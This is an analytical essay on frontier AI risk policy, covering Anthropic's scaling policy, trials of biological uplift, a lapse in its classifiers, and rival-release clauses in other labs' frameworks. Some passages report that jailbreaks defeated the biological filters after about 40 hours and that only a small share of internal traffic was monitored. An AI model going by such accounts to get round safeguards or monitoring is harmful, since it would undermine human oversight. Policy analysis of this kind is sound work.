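On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This was cautious, since Anthropic did not wait for proof that the change had already happened.

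The finding triggered the security, logging and testing duties in version 3.4 of the policy, but did not require Anthropic to pause or to make the strong safety argument it recommends to the whole industry.

The finding also means that heavy redactions in a Risk Report could require Anthropic to arrange an outside review. That could easily matter, because METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

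Anthropic's earlier policy would have required an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable, and would have required it at a lower level of capability. The current policy allows Anthropic to continue if it decides that the benefits justify the risks.

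## Whether risks and benefits can be measured well enough

A developer that releases a model because its benefits justify its risks needs to know the size of both. Under a veto, the developer only needs to know which side of each limit the model is on, so a model far from the limit doesn't need precise measurement. Biological weapons are a good test of whether developers can meet either requirement, because developers have run trials with human participants to measure uplift in this area.

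### What trials of biological uplift have found

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, access to the model raised scores by 38 points on plans to acquire a biological weapon. Meta had found no significant uplift from its older Llama 3 model on a similar planning task. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness nonprofit, describes a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving a complete answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

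Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, cites a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold uplift, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz is not very worried by an uplift of that size. He worries more about a tenfold acceleration, or about models that let people do things they could not do at all before. Whether a 1.42-fold uplift crosses a limit stated in percentage points also depends on how many people succeed without the model. If 1% do, the uplift adds less than half a point. It would reach the 25-point Berkeley limit only if about 60% already succeeded.

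For weapons more dangerous than any known agent, Anthropic relied in its February report on a mixture of automated tests and trials with experts. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 point in different directions:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions about harmless agents | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Difficult analysis of biological data | 0.615 | 0.573 for humans |
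| Computing tasks involving pathogens | Above the upper threshold on 3 of 6 | Above the lower threshold on all 6 |
| Protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, in an uplift trial with PhD-level experts | 5.6 critical failures on average | An average of 1.8 or more rules out the capability |
| Experts' reports on new biological methods | None concerned every reviewer | Some concerned some reviewers |

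The model beat the human scores on the automated tests. In the virus trial, however, the protocols contained three times the number of critical failures that Anthropic considered enough to rule out the danger. Experts who questioned the model for two days found that it made research faster and broader but invented citations and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold.

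Trials with people have continued to give the more reassuring results. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs produced no credible plan that relied heavily on the model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts such a project needs. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this finding rests mostly on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

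Tests with only a few experts can easily miss a real danger. Suppose a model could seriously help one expert in five. If three experts are chosen at random, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of them is someone the model could help. With nine experts, the chance is still 13%.

Analysts also disagree about what a written plan proves. If making a virus depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn only by practice, a good plan does little for a novice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge this assumption with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without training, but not how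 often, and it may not apply to viruses.

Records of actual misuse avoid the artificial setting of a trial, but they cover only the people a company catches. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of it involved the company's strongest models, so the report gives little evidence of how much uplift those models could provide.

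### The grey zone

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can make neither a good case that the risk is low nor a widely convincing case that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone with Opus 4 in May 2025 and was still in it more than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial.

Early safety policies assumed that developers would notice when a model crossed a line. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line to come both early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act. He expects developers to spend a long time between those two points.

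More testing may not close the gap, because some tests stop being informative as models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research no longer register gains in capability. A score near the maximum doesn't show how much better a model is than the one before it.

A developer can also resolve uncertainty about whether a model crosses a limit by redefining the limit. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. The Next Web reports that the threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already give relevant groups significant uplift, but finds that they don't meet the new definition. The new wording may describe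 the danger better, since help with routine work is less alarming than a replacement for a missing specialist. But a model that might have crossed the old limit is now below the new one, even though the evidence hasn't improved.

### Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons

The August report goes beyond verbal ratings and gives probabilities for an attack with a novel biological weapon. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic estimates the chance that each potential attacker tries to develop one, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon within a decade, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the three gives the risk from one attacker:

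| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| Risk per decade from one attacker | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Risk per decade from ten attackers | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Mowshowitz reports a total of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, and asks how many attackers Anthropic has in mind. Assuming ten attackers reproduces both ends of the range, so Anthropic probably assumed about that many, although this is an inference from the arithmetic.

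The high estimate is 400 times the low one because it comes from multiplying three probabilities, two of which vary tenfold and one fourfold. Anthropic expects the damage to be at least ten times that of Covid-19. If an attack killed 100 million people, the expected toll would range from 500 to 200,000 deaths a year. No realistic estimate of benefits could be precise enough to make up for that uncertainty.

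Mowshowitz thinks even the high end of the range is too low. Anthropic calls an attempt unlikely, but in February it cited credible evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist. If one of the ten attackers is certain to try, the range rises to between about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 26. Mowshowitz also thinks the estimated chance of use is implausibly low, given the history of accidents.

A release decision depends on how much risk the model adds, so even a precise version of this estimate would not settle it. Mowshowitz asks whether the chance of success should also depend on the help AI provides. If a model doubled that chance for every attacker, it would double the total risk. The added risk would then equal the original estimate, which could be anywhere from negligible to intolerable.

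Another way to estimate risk is to survey many people. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to predict the risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 under different assumptions about what AI could do. The median forecast is less likely to reflect one person's bias, but the forecasters may all share a mistaken assumption, and such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check soon how accurate the forecasts were.

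### Eleven months without filters

Estimating residual risk adds another source of error, because the developer has to know whether its safeguards are working. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback. Around 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, generated about 133 million exchanges there. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

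A software setting meant only for internal use caused the gap in filtering. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the same setting also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached human reviewers. In its February report, Anthropic had described regular tests that sent identical prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to check that the filters worked consistently, and had predicted that periods without working filters would be rare. When it published that report, the gap had already lasted about nine months.

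After finding the problem, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises where testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The review is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, since it covered all the traffic and most conversations were short. There is also good evidence that the earlier risk estimate was wrong. Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even attackers with basic technical training, and Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with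 one of them.

The same mistake could reverse a decision about Model X, whose biology risk is 4 with its filter and 12 without. If a share s of potential attackers can reach the model without the filter, the residual risk is

4(1 − s) + 12s = 4 + 8s.

The model exceeds its limit of 5 once more than one attacker in eight can avoid the filter. A developer could test the filter thoroughly and still get the decision wrong because it missed a way to reach the model.

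Limited monitoring also weakens the argument that nothing has gone wrong so far. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise another risk rating in August all occurred in a type of internal traffic, and Anthropic monitored only 0.2% of that traffic. At that rate, about 350 incidents would have to occur for a monitor to have a 50% chance of catching one, even if it recognised every incident in its sample.

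### How errors affect each rule

Under a veto, measurement error matters most when a model's true risk is close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, a model's true risk is 4, and estimates are normally distributed around the true risk with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate will exceed 5 if it is too high by more than half a standard deviation, so the veto will block this safe model 31% of the time. It is equally likely to permit a model with a true risk of 6. But if the true risk is 12, as it is for Model X without its filter, the veto will wrongly permit release about once in 4,000 cases.

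Net balancing depends on the difference between two totals, so it has no fixed threshold that a model can be safely above or below. Suppose publishing Model X's weights scores 53 and hosting it scores 51. If each total has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the developer will pick the wrong option 44% of the time. The wrong choice loses only 2 units if the expected values are right, but errors about catastrophic harm can be much larger.

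Harms such as epidemics vary enormously in size. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a normal distribution. If the median harm is 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the mean is

e^(σ²/2).

| σ | Median harm | Mean harm | Share of the mean from the worst 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 37% |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 75% |

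Two analysts who agree on the typical harm could still reach opposite conclusions about a model with a benefit of 50. One using a σ of 2 would release it, and one using a σ of 3 would withhold it. They would be disagreeing about outcomes so rare that they might never see one, yet those outcomes account for three-quarters of the expected harm when σ is 3.

A veto spares the developer from estimating expected harm only if it uses a capability threshold. The developer then only has to measure what the model can do, while whoever sets the threshold accounts for rare outcomes. That person is still uncertain about those outcomes, but can choose a cautious threshold without defending a precise estimate of harm for every release.

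Measurements of benefit are often weaker still. Anthropic's February report mentions that more than 10,000 scientists had used its research tools within 28 days. This shows that scientists find the tools worth trying, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries they made or how many they would have made anyway. A developer who wants to weigh such benefits against deaths needs evidence comparing results with and without AI, as it does for uplift.

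### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is in the grey zone, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. With the same limit of 5 and standard deviation of 2, and a requirement of 95% confidence, a developer who has to prove that a model is within the limit needs an estimate below 1.7, while a regulator who has to prove that it is over the limit needs one above 8.3. Neither can prove its case with an estimate between those figures.

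| Who must prove their case | Chance of blocking a model with a true risk of 4 | Chance of permitting a model with a true risk of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 87% | 0.1% |
| No one: the best estimate decides | 31% | 7% |
| The regulator | 2% | 56% |

The best choice depends on how harmful each mistake is. If the two models in the table are equally common, putting the burden on the developer is better than relying on the best estimate only when wrongly permitting the dangerous model does more than about nine times as much harm as wrongly blocking the safe one. A pandemic could easily be that harmful, but a rise in ordinary fraud might not be.

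The developer is in a much better position to collect the evidence because it has the model, the usage records and the money for trials. Outsiders could not have discovered, for example, that Anthropic's filters were missing from an entire platform. Anthropic accepts part of the burden of providing evidence when it recommends that developers make strong arguments for the safety of their models. In February it had "high uncertainty" about whether its best-protected models had reached the threshold for known weapons, but it judged that its safeguards met the standard anyway. It learned about the missing filters two months later.

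A burden of proof means little if the developer alone judges whether it has been met. Outside reviewers can find gaps in the developer's argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not object to how Anthropic presented its evidence on automated research, but found that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. When Anthropic published the August report, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of it.

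The main objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that they may be unable to meet it even for safe models. For a developer to prove its case four times out of five when the true risk is 4, the standard deviation would have to fall from 2 to about 0.4. If all the error came from small samples, that would take roughly 25 times as many participants. Withholding the model in the meantime also harms patients and researchers, who cannot produce the missing evidence themselves. Anthropic similarly fears that stronger filters against novel weapons would obstruct valuable biological research, and it doubts that reducing the risk to a very low level would justify the harm to society.

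A developer can reduce this problem by matching the burden of proof to the form of release. Giving vetted laboratories access needs less proof than giving the public access, because fewer people can misuse the model and the developer can withdraw access. The laboratories' work can also provide evidence about benefits, and attempts to defeat the safeguards can provide evidence about the remaining risk. Publishing the weights should require the strongest proof because it cannot be undone.

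## Whether a rival's release should loosen a limit

Once one company has published dangerous weights, a competitor prevents less harm by withholding a similar model, because the first one remains in circulation. In the earlier example, 9 of Model X's 12 units of biological harm would occur anyway through existing models, so blocking Model X prevents only the other 3. Users would still lose whatever Model X does better than the alternatives.

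A developer that holds back may also lose influence. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company at the frontier can lead its competitors towards safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If a veto makes a frontier company fall behind, its rivals face less of this pressure. A limit that one careful developer applies alone could then leave the world with more dangerous models than no limit would.

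Amodei acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still exert the pressure, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

A more basic problem with the point about available models is that every developer can make it. Ten companies with equally dangerous models could each say, correctly, that withholding their own would change little while the other nine stayed on the market. They could remove the danger by all withholding their models, but none of them gains by doing so first.

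### Static and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* distinguishes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A static baseline is the level of risk at a fixed date, such as 2023. A moving baseline is whatever is possible today, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The Forum warns that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, each within its limit, add up to a large one.

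Suppose each release may add up to 10% to existing risk. After ten releases that use the full allowance, risk has grown by a factor of

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

Nobody has broken the rule. The risk each release may add also grows with the total, so the tenth release adds 24% of the original risk. One reckless company can make this worse, because a release that doubles existing risk also doubles the amount the next developer may add.

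Letting each release add only a fixed amount of risk slows the rise in risk but doesn't stop it. If every release could add 10% of the original risk, ten releases would double it. To stop the rise, a rule has to limit how high risk can go. A developer could compare each model with the risk in a fixed baseline year, or regulators could cap the absolute risk from all models together.

In the table, ten companies release one model each. Every model can do what the earlier ones could and a little more. The risk in the baseline year is 1.

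| Rule | First release blocked | Final risk if all comply | Final risk if one company withholds its model and the rest ignore the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 10% to existing risk | None | 2.59 | Not applicable |
| No model may take risk above 1.5 times the baseline year | Fifth | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| Total risk may not exceed 2 | Eighth | 1.95 | 2.36 |

Both limits work well if every company follows them. A company that complies alone gives up its whole product to reduce the final risk by 9%, and reduces it even less if a rival supplies a similar product instead.

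### What it costs to comply alone

A developer that keeps to a fixed baseline when its rivals don't can still release any model that its safeguards hold within the limit, but it has to pay for those safeguards. A rival that skips the kind of monitoring OpenAI introduced for Astra, for example, saves the computing power. A cap on absolute risk is much harsher, because once rivals have pushed the total over the cap, a developer that respects it has to withhold every model that adds any risk at all.

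A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use as it ages. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a static standard does not reflect those changes. Trials get more awkward too, because the control group would have to work without any AI tool released since the baseline year.

Recent events suggest that a leading company can withstand at least a short delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay was for six weeks, and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said it could last longer if safety work went badly.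 Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

This is weak evidence about a longer pause. A six-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a finished model, and OpenAI had delayed its own training in September. Amodei still considers a general halt unworkable and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

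Both companies now want rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei proposes legislation to control the pace of development, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes shared safety standards. A common limit would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of complying alone, at least among the developers it covered.

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google and Meta

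OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses both a fixed baseline and one that can shift with rivals' releases. Its threshold for biological weapons compares the help a model could give a novice with the help available from the tools of 2021, so rivals' releases cannot move it. However, OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires for a model past that threshold in response to those releases.

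The exception applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI has to confirm this rigorously, and may then adjust its requirements only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

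The last condition is weak by itself. If a rival's safeguards stopped 50% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be the more protective of the two. Preventing such a drop therefore depends mostly on the first condition, which permits small increases in risk. Several companies with the same clause could each make a change that was not "meaningful" and together gradually raise the overall risk.

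Rivals can also influence a decision without the exception, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers their models when it judges safeguards. The framework doesn't specifically require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so these terms may change.

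Google's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, depends more on what other developers do. Google says its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some safeguards are much less valuable if only one company uses them. It may also adjust its security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Requiring wide availability is sensible, but the requirement about harm is less reassuring because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

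Meta's 2025 framework, since replaced, covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning harms that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. A rival's release could therefore put a danger outside the framework without Meta needing a special exception, changing its policy or announcing anything.

The EU's Code of Practice uses comparisons more narrowly. It exempts models from independent testing if they are similar to one that has already passed, but this does not raise the level of risk a company may accept. A company cannot qualify by comparing its model to a careless rival's, because the earlier model must itself have gone through the Code's process.

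### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's first exception, from 2023, which resembled a right of self-defence. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, when AI could help to prevent it. A competitor's weaker filters alone would not have met the conditions for this exception.

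The 2024 version of the clause could cover that competitor. It applied if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It no longer required an emergency, and the rival model did not have to be finished. Anthropic promised to remain more cautious than the other developer and to urge the US government to act.

Even then, loosening was an exception to a stronger rule. Anthropic's May 2025 policy still began with a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepts that readers could easily miss the warning.

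The 2026 rewrite reversed the default. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
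| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, although total risk may be highest in that case. Both promises also lapse when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

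Anthropic also decides when a model is "highly capable", meaning past its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. The card is dated the day before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true. Since the first promise covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", it could already apply if no competitor is close behind.

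An outside reviewer might disagree with a company about when its models crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's view does not put any of the promises into effect.

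Anthropic has stricter procedures for relying openly on marginal risk. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its Risk Report must cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how much the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

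The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the comparison plays a major role. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the industry's total. This is better than reporting marginal risk alone because readers can see the total rising, but it doesn't limit the total. Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and its competitors could say that the risks from Anthropic's models are unavoidable too.

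### Which rivals justify a looser limit

A rival's model is a good reason to loosen a limit if it has open weights, is already in wide use and is equally dangerous after determined fine-tuning, because attackers will keep their copies whatever the next developer does. In that case, Model X would add only 3 units, but the total would still reach 12. A regulator who wanted to prevent risk creep would therefore also need a fixed baseline or a cap.

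A rival's release is a much weaker reason to loosen a limit when the rival hosts its model behind working safeguards. Suppose the rival's model is as capable as Model X, but a filter keeps its biology risk at 4. Publishing Model X's weights would give attackers an unfiltered version and add 8 units of risk. The rival can also improve its filter or withdraw its model, which a developer can't do after publishing weights.

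A rival's expected release is an even weaker reason to loosen a limit. Suppose Model X supplies 12 units and there is a 50% chance that a rival will publish weights that supply 9. Model X's expected addition is then 12 − 4.5, or 7.5 units, and it adds the full 12 until the rival's weights appear. The rival's plans can also change, as OpenAI's did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and a developer who had already published a dangerous model because Astra was coming could not have taken it back.

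## What each rule rewards developers for doing

Even without a rival's model as an excuse to loosen its limit, a developer that wants to release a dangerous model can report a lower risk or, if its rule weighs benefits, a larger benefit. The choice of rule affects which of these is more tempting and how hard the developer works on safeguards in the months before it has a model to release.

### How a limit gets safeguards built

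A company that can't release its next model without a working filter has a strong reason to finish the filter in time. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later joined Anthropic, calls this a forcing function. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists it among his original goals, which never included a long voluntary pause. He expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety.

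Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. He says that researchers prioritized the company's classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decided who could have an exemption. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some of these people would have made the work a priority, which would have left the protection weak.

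He is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and critics dispute how strong the filters are. Oliver Habryka, replying to the essay, estimated that about ten hours of work could defeat any model's safeguards. Another commenter objected that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's claim about its filters did not cover at the time. A researcher behind that example added that getting past the biological filters later took about 40 hours, and that a patch followed. Needing 40 hours would not stop a determined group, but repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice.

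The policy had a more mixed effect on security. Anthropic expanded its security work and limited how fast data can leave its network, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this focus drew attention away from many smaller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

A veto also stops rewarding developers for reducing risk once they have met the limit. With its filter, Model X has a biology risk of 4 against a limit of 5, so under a veto the company gains nothing by reducing the risk to 2. Under net balancing, the same reduction would improve the total by 2 units. But net balancing sets no deadline for reducing risk, so a developer with a very useful model can release it first and improve the filter later.

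### The pressure to find a threshold uncrossed

Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy concerns the thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached. Crossing the next ones would have required the company to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or deployed its models only in very limited settings.

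This affected how Anthropic assessed risk. Staff knew that if they declared a threshold crossed, the policy would require the company to pause or slow down alone, which Karnofsky thought could damage it greatly with little public benefit. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that risk thresholds could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates, and Karnofsky describes that temptation from inside a company.

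Unreachable targets also misdirected effort. Staff had worked urgently on the jailbreak filters, which were difficult but possible to build. For security that could withstand attacks by states, they could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or make small improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, which he would finish faster if he aimed for a personal record rather than a world record.

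His account is better evidence of pressure than of bad decisions. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, and he gives no example of a wrong assessment. He also led the rewrite, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. Still, the pressure is easy to believe in, because the evidence often didn't show whether a risk was high or low, and a company in that position can choose the convenient reading without saying anything it knows to be false.

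Anthropic's risk ratings have become slightly less reassuring since it removed the automatic penalty. ai.rud.is notes that two of the four rose in the August report. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would become easier, but it is a weak test, because neither rating went above "low" and one rose after Anthropic discovered the missing filters.

### What critics say about dropping a commitment

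Habryka objects that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He imagines a website that promises never to share users' private messages with outsiders, then shares them after invoking a clause that lets it change its privacy policy. Users could have read the clause, but they would still have a fair complaint. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could not in practice revise its policy at will. He began pushing for the policy change in February 2025, and it took a year.

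Habryka also thinks the unreachable security target misled people outside the company. He had told Anthropic employees that they could not achieve security against state attackers, and he says they dismissed the warning. Meanwhile, he met people who wanted American companies to build powerful AI before China did and assumed those companies could stop China from stealing it. His account supports Karnofsky's view that the target was a bad one, but makes Anthropic's promise to meet it look worse.

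A company that drops a commitment when it becomes burdensome also leads others to trust its next one less. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable, keeping nine in ten burdensome promises, or unreliable, keeping three in ten. The outsider expects it to keep a given promise 60% of the time. After one broken promise, the chance that it is reliable falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the outsider expects it to keep the next promise only 37.5% of the time. If regulators draw the same conclusion about the whole industry, they will also put less trust in promises from a company that would keep them.

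Karnofsky preferred revising the policy early to waiting and then using its exception for rivals, because a last-minute exit would show other developers that they could scrap commitments once these became "sufficiently inconvenient". Announcing the change early probably protected Anthropic's reputation for candour, but it did less for the value of the company's promises, because outsiders cannot easily tell a principled revision from a convenient one when the company benefits either way.

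Even if Karnofsky is right that the pressure distorts judgment, Anthropic could have kept the limit and let an outside judge decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The conflict arises because the company that a pause would hurt also makes that decision. Karnofsky would still oppose the pause because he thinks it is usually unwise for one company to stop while others continue, but this is the same argument about rivals and depends little on distorted judgment.

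### Why benefits are easy to enlarge

Under net balancing, a company can admit a serious risk and still release the model, so it has less reason to deny the risk. But it has more reason to exaggerate the benefits, because it estimates them itself and profits from the release they justify.

In the first example, to get Model X past a veto, its developer would have to report a biology risk of 5 instead of 12, a reduction of more than half, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the tests. To get Model Y past a net balance, its developer would have to raise the estimated benefit from 30 to just over 39, an increase of about 30%, and there might be no test others could repeat to check it.

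The developer could count all the time that users save without subtracting what an older model would have saved them. It could also count a small chance that the model contributes to a cure, or credit the release with keeping a careful company at the frontier. Anthropic claimed that last benefit for its activities as a whole in February. An optimistic team may sincerely believe in all these benefits, and a sceptical colleague would have little evidence against them.

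Later events are also more likely to expose a hidden risk than an exaggerated benefit. If someone carries out an attack with a model's help, investigators may trace that help to the model, whereas a developer whose promised medicine fails to appear can say that the work needs another year.

Net balancing can also encourage useful work. If a company must show convincing evidence of benefits before release, it has a reason to compare laboratories that use its model with laboratories that don't, and to improve the model for work such as vaccine design. But if its own unsupported estimate is enough to justify release, it has less reason to run that comparison, which costs money and might produce a disappointing result.

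### When honest reporting pays

Suppose a developer privately knows that its model exceeds a risk limit. It gains 10 by releasing the model. If it misreports the risk, outsiders find out with probability p, and it then loses L through fines, lawsuits and lost trust. On average, misreporting is worth

10 − pL.

Under a veto, if no adequate safeguard exists, an honest developer withholds the model and gets 0, so it does better by being honest only if pL is greater than 10. Under a conditional veto, an honest developer that can build adequate safeguards at a cost of 3 releases the model and keeps 7, so it does better by being honest if pL is greater than 3.

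Under net balancing, if benefits exceed harms, the developer can report the risk honestly and still collect the full 10. If harms exceed benefits, it has to withhold the model or exaggerate the benefits. Outsiders discover the exaggeration with probability q, which is likely lower than p because benefits are harder to check. The table uses a loss of 40, with p at 20% and q at 5%.

| Rule and situation | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from misreporting | Honesty pays if L is above |
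|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, no adequate safeguards exist | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| Conditional veto, safeguards cost 3 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| Net balancing, benefits exceed harms | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Net balancing, harms exceed benefits | 0 | 8 | 200 |

The first two rows support Karnofsky's advice about achievable targets. A loss of 40 is too small to keep the developer honest when the safeguards aren't achievable, but more than enough when they are. Net balancing gives the best incentives when the model deserves release and the worst when it doesn't. In the last row, the loss would have to be four times as large as under the veto to make honesty the developer's better option.

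Real fines may be far too small. If each unit is worth $10 million, release brings in $100 million and the loss in the first row would have to exceed $500 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so lawsuits and lost trust would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

The example assumes a developer that cares only about its own payoff, which is too cynical about many of the people who do this work. It also assumes, too optimistically, that the developer knows the truth and that outsiders could prove it had lied. When test results are ambiguous, p may be close to zero. If p were 1%, the loss would have to exceed 1,000 for honesty to be the developer's better option under the veto.

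### What METR's reviews have found

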